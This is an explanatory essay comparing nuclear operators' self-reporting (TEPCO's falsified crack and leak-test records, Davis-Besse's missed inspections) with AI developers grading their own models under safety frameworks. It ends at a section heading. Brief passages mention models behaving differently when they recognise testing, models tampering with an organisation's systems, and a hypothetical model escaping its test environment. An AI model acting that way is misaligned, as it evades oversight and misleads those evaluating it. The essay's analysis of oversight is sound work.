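# Falsified nuclear safety records, reporting thresholds, and AI developers that grade their own models

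## How nuclear operators and AI developers report on themselves

In self-reporting, a company examines its own plant or product, judges how serious any fault is, and tells a regulator or the public what it found. Nuclear power has worked this way for decades. A reactor's operator (the "licensee" in American usage) looks for cracks and leaks, decides whether they matter, and determines whether it must report them to the regulator. Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now do something similar. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, compare the results with rules they wrote themselves, and choose most of what they publish. Self-grading is a company's own judgement of how dangerous its plant, model or incident is, when that judgement determines what the company must do next.

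### Why regulators rely on the company

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has kept resident inspectors at every plant since 1977, and its specialists make another 10 to 25 routine inspections at each plant every year. But the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* says the utility is responsible for running the plant safely, and describes the agency's own work as "selective inspections". Inspectors check samples, chosen by risk and past experience, because, according to an older NRC text, "it would be impossible to review every aspect of licensee performance."

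Until this year, the NRC's baseline programme, the minimum inspection that every plant receives, took 2,012 hours per site per year, according to *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, his written vote as an NRC commissioner in March 2026. That is roughly one person's working year, for a site that hundreds of people run around the clock. The commission then voted for a leaner programme. Together with savings from 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections, it cuts baseline hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American watchdog group, once guessed that inspectors see perhaps 1 in 20 of the tasks at a plant. Even if that guess is wrong by a wide margin, the operator still does most of the checking. The group also reasoned that every problem inspectors find stands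 for 19 that they miss, which is too simple because inspectors do not pick tasks at random.

Inspectors mainly check whether the operator's own system for finding faults works. Crowell quotes the programme's stated goal, which is to "establish confidence that each licensee is detecting and correcting problems". One old NRC document describes independent observation of the plants as a secondary aim, "sharply constrained" by law and by the agency's resources. A team now visits every three years to review an operator's corrective action programme (its internal list of faults and what it did about them). According to NRC slides, this takes two inspectors and an average of 35 hours a year. Operators will also take over leading security drills from the NRC by 2028, while the agency observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

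Regulators have good reasons to rely on a plant's operator. Its staff know the plant's quirks and can reach the pipes, many of which are accessible only during a shutdown. The operator also has the earlier measurements needed to interpret new ones. Without this help, a regulator would need nearly a second workforce at every site.

AI regulators depend on companies even more heavily, partly because the law is designed that way. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets developers design their own risk management because they "hold much of the relevant technical expertise", in the words of *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which drew it partly from the history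 of consumer products and energy.

So far, AI developers' reports on their own models are taken on trust more than they are verified. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside testers have mostly worked through an API, an interface for sending a model requests and reading its answers, and could not see the developer's live internal systems. Testers also need the developer's invitation. OpenAI promises to use third parties "when available and feasible", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind "as appropriate". When the paper was written, evaluators had worked inside a developer's systems twice, once for three weeks and once for six days.

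A reactor is hard for a regulator to overlook, but a regulator may not know about an AI model that a company uses only internally. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), officials cannot compel a company to disclose facts about an internal model's training and capabilities until they establish that a law covers the model, but they need those facts to establish that it does.

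### The five steps of a self-report

Between a fault and its remedy, any self-report passes through five steps.

| Step | Reactor operator | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | Inspection | Evaluation or monitoring |
| Recording | Inspection record | Log |
| Grading | Safety judgement | Severity grade |
| Reporting | Report to the regulator | Disclosure to an authority or the public |
| Acting | Repair or shutdown | Stronger safeguards or a pause |

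Each step can use only what the previous step passes on. An operator looks for defects by, for example, sending a technician to test a weld with an ultrasonic probe. An AI developer runs evaluations, which are sets of tasks meant to show whether a model could help make a weapon or break into a network, and monitors what its models do in use, including inside the company. Looking is harder for the developer because a model, unlike a crack in a weld, can react to being tested. Models increasingly recognise that they are under test and may then behave differently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so an honest search can miss a problem.

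Another person can check a finding only once it is recorded. At a plant, the record is the inspection sheet and the entry in the corrective action programme, while at an AI developer it is mostly the log, a stored trace of what a model did. In both cases, the company keeps the record. Under the NRC's new rules, an unknown share of minor deficiencies, which inspectors used to write up in public reports, will appear only in the operator's own programme, as Crowell warned in his vote.

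The company or a regulator then assigns the defect, capability or incident a severity grade, which is its level of seriousness. At a reactor, the operator's engineers first judge whether a part can do its job until the next inspection. The NRC has its own colour scale, which runs from green (little or no effect on safety) through white and yellow to red. It applies the colours to its inspectors' findings and to performance figures, which the plants compile themselves and submit every three months.

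AI developers grade their own models. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for one class of risk from "very low" to "low". This class includes models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. The rating is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), much of which concerns misalignment, meaning a model that pursues ends or uses means its developer did not intend. Anthropic built the models, monitored them and chose the wording of the rating. Its own model, Claude, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

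OpenAI went through all five steps publicly that same month. It concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in an unreleased model, and it published that conclusion, giving transparency as its reason. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its work on stronger monitoring and containment. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). A company can therefore give itself a grade that sets back its own plans, but one case is weak evidence of how often companies choose a more convenient grade instead.

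### What a safety framework is

AI developers take their grades from their safety frameworks, which are published rules that tie the capabilities or behaviour of their models to safeguards. The first framework appeared in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen developers pledged to publish one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the main component of these frameworks "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, then the developer adds security, limits on use and real-time monitoring.

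OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two grades, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Other companies' scales had different consequences in the versions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compared. Meta's High meant "do not release" and its Critical meant "stop development", while at the chip maker Nvidia a higher score mainly changed who had to approve the model, from engineering teams up to an independent committee.

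These scales differ from an engineer's limit on crack depth in two ways. First, most have no numerical risk threshold like those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's High covers capabilities that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and reasonable people could disagree about whether a given model fits. Second, the company that applies the scale also writes it. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has been on version 3.4 since July 2026, a "voluntary framework". California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, but developers still draft the contents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established way for anyone else to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

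### One crack, treated in three ways

Suppose a technician runs a probe along a weld in a cooling pipe and measures a crack 9 millimetres deep. This example and all its figures are invented.

In the first version, a supervisor changes the 9 to a 2. This is falsification, which means knowingly creating a false record or altering a record to make it false. Everyone who later relies on the sheet, including honest colleagues, works from a false number. Tokyo Electric Power's concealment of cracks at its reactors is the best-known example.

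In the second case, the sheet still reads 9, but the company's summary for the regulator lists the welds inspected and leaves out the crack. Every sentence in the summary is true. Omission means leaving a relevant fact out of a record or report, whether or not a rule required that fact, so an omission can be legal.

The third version, under-grading, is harder to identify. It means assigning a lower severity than the evidence supports, whether by intent or through slanted judgement. In this case the record is correct and the regulator has the measurement, but an engineer must estimate how much the crack will grow before the next inspection in four years. The pipe is unsafe once the crack passes 15 millimetres. At 1 millimetre a year the crack will reach 13 millimetres, and the engineer can class it as minor. At 3 millimetres a year it will reach 21. The engineer is under-grading the crack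 if they use the slower rate when the evidence favours the faster one.

A second probe on the same weld would expose the falsified sheet, and anyone with both the sheet and the summary would spot the omission. Neither check would catch the under-graded crack, because the documents are consistent with each other. Catching it takes another engineer with the same data and the time to dispute the grade. Even then, the motive for the low grade may remain unclear, perhaps even to the engineer who gave it. An operator can also avoid all three kinds of misreporting by never running the probe. Missed inspections were part of the reason corrosion progressed so far in the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse in Ohio.

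The same distinctions apply to AI. If a model under test escaped its restricted environment and reached an outside computer without doing damage, that would be a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Deleting lines from the log would be falsification. Publishing the model's test results without the episode would be omission, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively. Describing the episode fully and accurately but rating it "low severity" might be under-grading, or the rating might be right. Published material rarely resolves such doubts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that readers usually cannot tell whether negative findings "were softened or withheld".

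### Triggers and reporting thresholds

A trigger is the grade or event at which a burdensome duty begins, such as a shutdown, a delay or stronger safeguards. A reporting threshold is the level above which a company must report an event to a regulator. The two can be set at different levels, though people tend to confuse them because both separate the serious from the trivial.

Suppose an operator finds a crack 9 millimetres deep in a pipe. If the rules require operators to report cracks deeper than 5 millimetres and repair those deeper than 10 before restarting the reactor, the operator reports the crack and restarts without repairing it. If the two thresholds are reversed, the operator pays to repair the crack but doesn't have to report it, so neither the regulator nor other plants with the same pipe learn of it.

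An AI developer sets most of the triggers in its safety framework, usually based on what a model can do, while the law bases the reporting threshold on what has happened. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report a "critical safety incident", as their statutes define it. A model's grade can therefore oblige its developer to hold back a release even though no reportable event has occurred, and a near miss inside the company may not meet the legal threshold.

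A report causes a company some embarrassment and paperwork, but the larger loss usually comes from the action that a finding triggers. An idle reactor earns nothing, and a developer that pauses a training run gives its rivals time. The engineer who picks the growth rate for the crack and the team that decides whether a model is High or Critical each work for the company that would bear the loss. It is therefore unclear whether these companies can be trusted to set the grades that determine their own losses.

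Brundage and colleagues are skeptical of AI developers assessing their own models, and write that companies "grading their own homework" have "a checkered track record in many industries". Bommasani and colleagues see more value in industry's expertise, provided someone independent can check the claims. Both groups would still let the company make the first assessment, which is hard to avoid while the company has the access, staff and data.

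## False records at Tokyo Electric Power

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Japan's largest utility, ran seventeen reactors at three sites: Fukushima Daiichi, Fukushima Daini and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Between 1977 and 2002 its staff left cracks out of inspection reports, changed dates, and sometimes rigged tests that government inspectors were observing. Most of the detail comes from TEPCO's investigations of itself, which it ran after others had pressed it to act. The totals therefore include only what the company found and admitted, and the true number may be higher.

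### The parts and the inspections

All seventeen were boiling water reactors, in which water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam drives a turbine. The core shroud is a stainless steel cylinder, made of short welded rings, that surrounds the fuel inside the vessel. According to Kobayashi's *Trouble hiding of Atomic Power Plant*, the shroud supports the core, channels cooling water through it, and in an accident acts as a partition so that water can cover the fuel. The steam dryer, higher up, removes droplets from the steam before it reaches the turbine. Neither part contains the reactor's pressure, but a crack that runs most of the way around a shroud weld is still serious because it could let one ring shift against the next.

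Steel under tension in hot reactor water can crack slowly, a process called stress corrosion cracking. Japanese regulators asked for inspections of the parts around the core after defects appeared in reactors of the same American design elsewhere, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems.

The law required a periodic inspection about once a year, with the reactor shut down and government inspectors checking a set list of items. During the same shutdown, TEPCO examined other parts in what its English documents call a "self-imposed inspection". It hired General Electric (GE), the American company that designed the reactor, for much of this work. The findings went into an English report and a Japanese one. No law at the time required these extra inspections, so the shroud, an important part, was covered largely by TEPCO's own checks.

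### The 29 cases

On 17 September 2002 TEPCO published its findings on 29 suspect cases that GE had pointed out. Its investigators had compared GE's English documents with TEPCO's records and interviewed about 70 people, about 50 of them employees, according to TEPCO's *Report on the Investigation into Inspection and Maintenance Problems* (2002). They found improper conduct in 16 cases and none in the other 13. The counts below follow the case list in TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified*.

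| Part | Improper | Not improper |
|---|---|---|
| Core shroud | 9 | 0 |
| Steam dryer | 2 | 1 |
| Access hole cover (closes an opening beside the shroud) | 2 | 1 |
| Jet pump (drives water through the core) | 1 | 7 |
| Core spray sparger (sprays the fuel in an emergency) | 1 | 0 |
| In-core monitor housing (tube for instruments) | 1 | 0 |
| Shroud head bolts | 0 | 3 |
| A lost set of wrenches | 0 | 1 |

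Every shroud case was improper. In three of the 13 cleared cases, TEPCO had replaced cracked bolts and told the ministry. In nine others it had told the ministry nothing, and the list clears it because the company judged a report unnecessary. One of those nine concerns signs of cracks in a thin measuring pipe at Fukushima Daiichi 6, but the reason given is that worn wedges do not affect a jet pump. The same sentence clears six other cases that did involve wedges. This is probably a copying error, but it means the list gives no reason that applies to the pipe.

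The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), divided the cases the same way, 16 to 13. The Atomic Energy Commission's *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について* (2002), a Japanese government summary of the affair, records that NISA then sorted the 16 by what TEPCO might have breached. In six cases the company might have failed to meet technical standards or keep required records. In five it might have ignored official guidance on reporting, or reported something untrue. The last five were simply poor practice. Much of the concealment may therefore have broken no law.

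### How staff hid the cracks

The most common method was to leave cracks out of the Japanese report. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 1, inspections in 1994, 1996 and 1997 found signs of cracks in the shroud, but only the English report mentioned cracks. The same happened with the shrouds at Fukushima Daiichi 1, 3, 4 and 5. Careless translation could explain one such omission but probably not five. There is also a record of intent at Fukushima Daini 3, where GE proposed in June 1997 to mention the signs of cracks in the report and TEPCO declined.

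When the company eventually reported a defect, it sometimes gave a false date of discovery. Staff found cracks in a jet pump pipe at Fukushima Daiichi 1 in September 1996 but reported finding them that November. At Fukushima Daini 3, they confirmed cracks in the shroud in May 2001 but gave the date as 6 July.

Some of the concealment was physical. In 1993 an inspection found a crack in the core spray sparger of Fukushima Daiichi 1. Staff fixed four clamps over it and painted them black so that nobody would notice them. The ministry did not learn of the crack until 1999, and the date it was given was false.

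Fukushima Daiichi 2 is the most troubling of the shroud cases because the ministry had been warned. In 1998, after an anonymous tip about cracks, inspectors came to look at the old shroud, which was about to be discarded. TEPCO staff deleted the cracks from the report and asked for the same deletion in the English version so that the two would agree. The inspectors did look at the steel itself, but staff had set a metal plate at the base of the shroud's stand to block their view.

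Contractors helped keep the paperwork consistent. TEPCO had repaired the steam dryer at Fukushima Daini 1 in both 1993 and 1995, but it asked GE for data sheets showing that all the welding was done in 1995. At Fukushima Daiichi 4, TEPCO did not disclose a crack found in an instrument housing in 1992. It asked the plant's manufacturer to revise the data to match what TEPCO had told the ministry, and later made further changes to hide the revision.

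TEPCO's *Motives and Background to Problems with Maintenance Work at Nuclear Power Plants* gives a believable account of how the falsification developed. Maintenance staff wanted to restart their reactors on schedule and believed they did not need to report harmless defects. They first deleted defects and repairs from the records to avoid an argument over whether to report them. Any later disclosure then had to be consistent with the incomplete records, so they falsified dates and hid repairs as well.

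### Two years from the tip to publication

On 3 July 2000, Japan's industry ministry, then called MITI, received a letter from a man in the United States who had worked on inspections for GE. He wrote that the steam dryer at Fukushima Daiichi 1 had six cracks in 1989, bad enough that the dryer needed replacing, and that he had to sign a report that omitted them.

The ministry telephoned TEPCO the next day and asked it to check. TEPCO replied that it could not confirm the problem, and officials who visited the plant in September found nothing either, according to unnamed sources in The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002). The ministry did not arrange to meet the man who had written to it.

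The ministry also revealed the informant's identity to TEPCO. In August he had asked officials not to identify him. In November he sent a second tip, about a GE engineer who had lost his job over a wrench left beneath a shroud, and agreed that officials could reveal his identity to the people involved. On 25 December the ministry sent TEPCO papers bearing his signature, along with notes of his conversations with officials. The Japan Times called this a violation of government policy on informants but did not mention his November consent, which makes the matter less clear-cut. A review committee that the ministry later set up still judged the disclosure extremely inappropriate, because TEPCO did not need his name to look for cracks and the papers also contained private information about him.

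In January 2001 the government reorganised its ministries. MITI became METI, and NISA, a new agency within it, took over the inquiry. For most of that year the inquiry consisted of letters. In June NISA suggested that TEPCO ask GE about the dryer. According to TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*, TEPCO wrote to GE, which answered in July that the man who had led the job no longer worked there. NISA did not decide to question GE itself until 11 October 2001, fifteen months after the first letter.

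That decision led to further disclosures. In March 2002 GE told NISA that it suspected alterations in other inspection reports, and in May it told TEPCO of 24 further cases. TEPCO started an internal inquiry at the end of May and gave NISA an outline in August. NISA and TEPCO made the case public on 29 August 2002, almost 26 months after the letter arrived.

In its first public statement, TEPCO (2002) said the problems "came to light following notification" by a GE subsidiary, and did not mention the letter of 2000. METI denied a cover-up and said it could not go public before it had investigated. This defence has some merit, because publishing an unproven accusation would have been unfair to TEPCO and might have exposed the informant, but it does not explain why the investigation was so slow. The review committee found that officials should have contacted the informant early, used their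 legal power to demand a report from TEPCO, and pressed harder during the long stretches when almost nothing happened. It also doubted that they had ever meant to publish sooner. The industry minister, Takeo Hiranuma, whose own ministry had held the letter since July 2000, called the damage to public confidence "absolutely abominable", according to The Japan Times' *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002).

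### The containment leak test

A more serious case emerged that October, involving a leak test at Fukushima Daiichi 1. The test checks the primary containment vessel, a steel shell around the reactor meant to hold in radioactive steam if a cooling pipe breaks. Staff fill the vessel with pressurized gas, seal it and measure how fast the pressure falls. The limit was a leak of 0.5% a day. The test was part of the statutory inspection, and a government inspector was present.

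TEPCO hired five outside lawyers to investigate the tests of 1991 and 1992. They interviewed 28 TEPCO employees and seven people who had worked on the tests for Hitachi, the contractor. According to their summary, *東京電力社外調査団調査結果の概要*, the pressure kept falling during the 1991 test and a search failed to find the leak. Five employees, including a department head at the plant, decided to open a valve that let compressed air into the vessel. Hitachi's side carried out the work, and the air was still flowing while the inspector watched the test.

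The next year staff did find a leak, at a valve on a waste pipe. Six employees had a plate inserted to block the pipe, and when the pressure still did not settle, they injected air again. *Interim Findings of the Investigation Team*, by TEPCO's outside investigators, reports that staff repaired the valve during the following periodic inspection. This timing suggests that the reactor ran in the meantime with a valve staff knew was faulty.

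Adding gas during the test hides a leak because the test infers the leak rate from the drop in pressure. Suppose, using invented figures, that the limit is 0.5% of the vessel's gas a day. A vessel that loses 1% a day while staff add 0.8% shows a loss of only 0.2% and passes, even though it leaks at twice the limit. The real leak rates for 1991 and 1992 remain unknown, so TEPCO could not show that the containment met its limit in either year.

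The lawyers found several motives. The leak test came at the end of the inspection, when the reactor was nearly ready to restart, and no earlier test had failed. Summer demand for electricity was approaching. The maintenance section was overworked, and staff saw little danger in a poor result because the containment matters only in an accident, which they thought unlikely. The lawyers found no cheating in the leak tests of 205 other periodic inspections, but for those they relied largely on TEPCO's own survey.

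NISA concluded that TEPCO had broken the reactor regulation law. The company had also obstructed a government inspection, an offence under the electricity law, but the three-year statute of limitations had expired. NISA ordered Fukushima Daiichi 1 to shut down for a year and said that deliberate deception involving such an important safety function was unprecedented.

### Resignations and idle reactors

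TEPCO had already announced, on 2 September 2002, the resignations of its chairman, its president, the executive vice president in charge of nuclear power and two senior counsellors. It later disciplined 35 people connected with its nuclear business. Modern Power Systems reports that, over the leak tests, TEPCO dismissed one employee and punished eight more, and Hitachi cut its president's pay. METI disciplined the head of NISA and other officials. TEPCO also put aside its plan to load fuel containing recycled plutonium.

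The exposure of the false records hurt TEPCO most by shutting down its reactors. The company had to stop them for fresh inspections, and the governments of the areas around the plants had a say in when they could restart. TEPCO had hoped to keep two units at Fukushima Daiichi running through the spring of 2003, but gave way when the prefecture called for thorough checks. By mid-April all seventeen reactors were out of service. According to Hanaoka's *Social acceptance of nuclear power generation*, the power supply in TEPCO's area reached a critical state that summer. Staff had hidden defects partly to avoid longer shutdowns, most of them in the early and middle 1990s, years before the company as a whole faced the consequences.

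### What TEPCO disclosed in 2007

After the scandal, TEPCO spent five months reviewing about eight million pages of work reports and inspection records. In February 2003 it announced that it had found no breaches of technical standards or reporting duties, only 73 points where quality control needed work, according to its *原子力発電所点検作業の不祥事に対する再発防止と安全確保に向けた今後の取り組み* (2004).

In late 2006 the company discovered false cooling-water temperature data at Fukushima Daiichi, and the ministry ordered it to investigate again. The Japan Times' *Tepco must probe 199 plant check coverups* (2007) reported that on 31 January 2007 TEPCO admitted falsifying data in government inspections 199 times between 1977 and 2002. The cases involved 13 of its 17 reactors. *Eradicate power companies' fraud in evading inspection of nuclear power plants*, an editorial in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper Akahata, reported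 that 52 of the cases concerned emergency cooling.

The earlier review missed all this partly because it covered the company's voluntary inspections. The new one examined the statutory tests and relied more on people's accounts. Investigators interviewed about 60 veterans of past inspections and held group discussions with some 1,900 technical staff, according to TEPCO's *法定検査に関するデータ処理における改ざんの有無についての調査結果（原子力発電設備）概要* (2007). These conversations probably made the difference, because records alone may not reveal tampering. If someone adjusts a gauge before a test, the inspection sheet records a false reading, and a review of even eight million pages may find nothing wrong.

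The worst case was at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 1 in May 1992. The day before an inspection of the emergency systems, the motor failed on a pump that helps remove heat from the reactor. Staff set the motor's circuit breaker to a test position, in which the control circuit works but no current reaches the motor. When the inspection began, the control room lights showed the pump starting, and the system passed. The reactor started up on 16 May, but the pump remained out of order until the evening of 18 May.

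Other cases are less alarming, and some are odd. At the same plant, staff closed a valve leading to a pressure gauge during leak tests of the main steam valves, so the gauge could not show a drop in pressure. At Fukushima Daiichi 1, the official test procedure contained unsuitable values for some instruments. For almost twenty years, staff set the instruments wrongly to match the procedure, passed the inspection, and then reset them correctly before starting the reactor. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7, staff recorded checks of an alarm that did not exist, because the procedure, copied from the neighbouring unit, listed one.

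TEPCO concluded that none of these cases had affected safety, and graded them from A to D by how badly they undermined the inspection or the plant's operating rules. Only the broken pump received an A. The company was again grading its own misconduct, but this time it published the facts behind each grade, and outsiders could dispute the grades. According to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*, punishment was unlikely because the three-year limit had passed.

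In March 2007 TEPCO disclosed that five of the 137 control rods at Fukushima Daiichi 3 had slipped out of place during an inspection in November 1978. This had probably set off a nuclear chain reaction that lasted seven and a half hours, according to Japan Press Weekly's *7 1/2 hour-long N-plant criticality accident concealed for nearly 30 years* (2007). Other Japanese utilities also announced falsifications and abnormal events that they had covered up, "one after the other", in the words of the Atomic Energy Commission's *Toward Recovery of the Public's Confidence in Efforts to Assure the Safety* (2007).

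### The defence that the cracks were harmless

From its first statement in 2002, TEPCO maintained that the defects had posed no danger. NISA agreed that the 29 cases had no serious impact on the reactors then running, and GE had told TEPCO much the same. TEPCO had since replaced or modified the equipment in 18 of the cases. Cracks of this kind usually grow slowly, and a cracked shroud can often stay in service safely for years. Japan accepted this soon afterwards and changed the law to let operators run a reactor with a known crack if they first estimate how far it will grow. I see no good reason to think any of these cracks was about to cause an accident.

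That is a mitigation, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The safety analysis came from TEPCO and GE, the two companies that had produced the disputed records. TEPCO gave NISA the final version on 28 August 2002, and NISA published its verdict the next day. At Fukushima Daiichi 2 and 3 and Fukushima Daini 3, some of the hidden cracks ran almost all the way round a shroud. At four reactors, TEPCO also never studied in detail the cracks in the shrouds it removed, so it missed a chance to check its estimates against the actual steel.

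The defence does not cover the leak tests, because nobody knows their true results. It is also weak for the broken pump. TEPCO argued in 2007 that the remaining systems could have cooled the reactor, and that the rules allowed a running reactor to continue for 30 days with one such pump out of order. But the same rules required immediate tests of the other pumps, and TEPCO could find no record of those tests.

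Even where the engineers were right about a crack, hiding it kept outsiders from checking their judgement and operators of similar reactors from learning from it. TEPCO later accepted part of this in its *原子炉格納容器漏洩率検査に係る問題について（最終報告）* (2002). In the report, TEPCO's president told the industry minister that safety was not for the company to decide alone, and that it was a self-serving reading of safety to believe a somewhat leaky containment made no practical difference.

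These false records did not cause the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. An earthquake and tsunami knocked out power to the cooling systems. Years earlier, TEPCO had replaced the cracked shrouds in the three reactors that melted down.

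## Missing inspections and incomplete statements at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, a few months before TEPCO's false records became public, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid had eaten through the steel, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the cooling water. TEPCO's staff had hidden cracks they found, but nobody at Davis-Besse had examined the steel where the hole was growing. The operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), had nonetheless used its past inspections to argue that the reactor could safely keep running.

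### How the acid ate through the lid

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor. Unlike TEPCO's boiling water reactors, it keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stay liquid at about 600°F (315°C). Operators dissolve boric acid in the water to help control the nuclear reaction, because boron absorbs neutrons.

The lid, or vessel head, is an 80-ton carbon steel cap bolted to the top of the vessel. Sixty-nine nickel-alloy tubes called nozzles pass through it, most of them for the rods that control the reaction. Boric acid can corrode carbon steel, but the lid's inner face has a thin lining of stainless steel, which resists the acid.

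Stress corrosion, which had also cracked TEPCO's core shrouds, opened a long crack in the wall of nozzle 3, near the top of the lid, and water seeped through it to the carbon steel outside. Some escaping water can stay liquid, although engineers expected it to flash into steam and leave dry crystals of boric acid, which do little harm to hot steel. As water evaporates, the acid in the remaining liquid grows more concentrated and far more corrosive, and it can sit against the steel under a crust of dry crystals. Laboratory tests had already measured corrosion of about 4 inches a year under such conditions. At that rate the acid could corrode through the lid in less than the two years between refuelling shutdowns, although at Davis-Besse it probably took at least four years.

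FENOC later calculated that nozzle 3 had leaked about 0.025 gallons (0.1 litres) a minute, one-fortieth of the rate the plant's rules allowed for leaks of unknown origin.

FENOC's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002) describes a hole about 6.6 inches (17 cm) long and 4 to 5 inches (10 to 13 cm) across at its widest. It went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel, leaving a liner that averaged about 0.3 inches (8 mm) thick. The liner was designed to prevent corrosion, not to hold back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water. If the emergency systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

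How close the plant came to a breach is uncertain. In April 2002 FENOC wrote that it would not have expected the damaged nozzles, in the condition they were found, to breach the cooling system. Two years later the NRC estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months, but warned that nobody knew the rates of corrosion and cracking well.

### Six years of warning signs

The best account of what staff saw before 2002 is the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, which a team of the agency's own employees completed in September 2002. Staff had an explanation or a workaround for each sign of degradation.

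| Sign | Explanation or response at the plant | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Boric acid on the lid in 1996, 1998 and 2000 | Past leaks from flanges (bolted joints) above the lid | Staff found no flange leaks in 1996 and only minor ones in 1998, yet the deposits grew |
| Red or brown colour in the acid | The deposits were old | The colour came from rusting steel |
| Unexplained loss of cooling water from 1998 | Leaking relief valves | After repairs in 1999, the loss was still three to five times its old level |
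| Air coolers caked with acid | The same valves and flanges | Staff had to clean the coolers 11 more times after the repairs |
| Clogged filters on radiation monitors | Extra air filters and new sampling points | The monitors were there to detect leaks |

The relief valves could explain some of the lost water but not so much acid, because they release steam from the top of a tank, and steam carries far less boric acid than the water below it. Flange leaks were a reasonable guess because the plant had always had them. But staff checked the flanges during a shutdown in 1999, found no leaks, and often still blamed flange leaks afterward.

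The filters on the leak monitors are the clearest case of staff treating a symptom. They normally needed changing once a month, but between 1998 and 2002 they clogged so often that the monitors went out of service hundreds of times. In May 1999 the filters began to collect a reddish-brown dust, which a laboratory identified as iron oxide that "probably was formed from a very small steam leak." FENOC responded by filtering the air inside the reactor building and moving the sampling points to places where the filters clogged less. At FENOC's request, the NRC also relaxed a rule that could force a shutdown within hours when monitors were out of service. According to the task force, none of the plant's internal reports on the filters considered the possibility that the monitors were detecting a real leak.

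Boric acid had already damaged a large valve at Davis-Besse in 1998, dissolving one of its nuts completely and 93% of another. The NRC cited the company for a violation, and FENOC gave some of its staff an hour's training that covered the signs of corrosion. In May 2001 one of the plant's engineers presented the lessons at an industry workshop, including that staff had failed to recognise red or brown acid as a sign of serious damage. By then the plant's staff had been seeing rust-coloured acid on the reactor lid for five years.

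### Why nobody saw the steel

A metal structure surrounds the lid, and staff could look inside only through 18 openings near its base, each about the size of a paperback book. In 1996 an engineer recorded that the camera could cover only 50 to 60% of the lid. It could not reach the centre, where nozzle 3 stands. His report stayed open for almost three years, and staff closed it partly because they assumed that dry acid would not corrode the steel.

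Larger openings would have solved the problem. Staff proposed them in 1990, but the company cancelled the work in 1992. Staff proposed it again in 1994, and the company then put it off at least 11 times, mainly because of the cost. Over roughly the same period, FENOC and its predecessors cut the plant's engineering staff from 218 to 123.

The shutdown of spring 2000 was the best chance to find the hole. On the inspection videotape, workers talk of "mountains" and "piles" of acid, and at one point the camera gets stuck in it. Workers washed the lid with hot water, but the equipment was removed after the first day without anyone consulting the engineer in charge of the job. One manager later said the schedule contributed to the decision not to finish. Acid remained around the central nozzles, and the task force found no sign that anyone had inspected the steel there.

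However, the work order recorded that the job had gone ahead "without deviations", and a staff newsletter announced that workers had "successfully cleaned" the lid. The plant's quality auditors also praised the cleaning, after reading a report about it without looking at the lid or the tapes. These records misled outsiders as well as colleagues, some of whom read the newsletter and believed that the whole lid was clean.

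The industry's safety case depended on this kind of inspection. In 1993 the industry argued, and the NRC agreed, that a leaking nozzle would take about six years to weaken a lid seriously, and that inspectors would notice the acid long before then. For reactors of Davis-Besse's design, the argument relied on operators repairing leaking flanges and cleaning the lid at every refuelling. Neither the NRC nor the owners' association checked that they did. French regulators, by contrast, made operators remove the insulation and inspect the bare lid at every refuelling after a nozzle leaked at the Bugey plant in 1991.

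### What FENOC told the NRC in 2001

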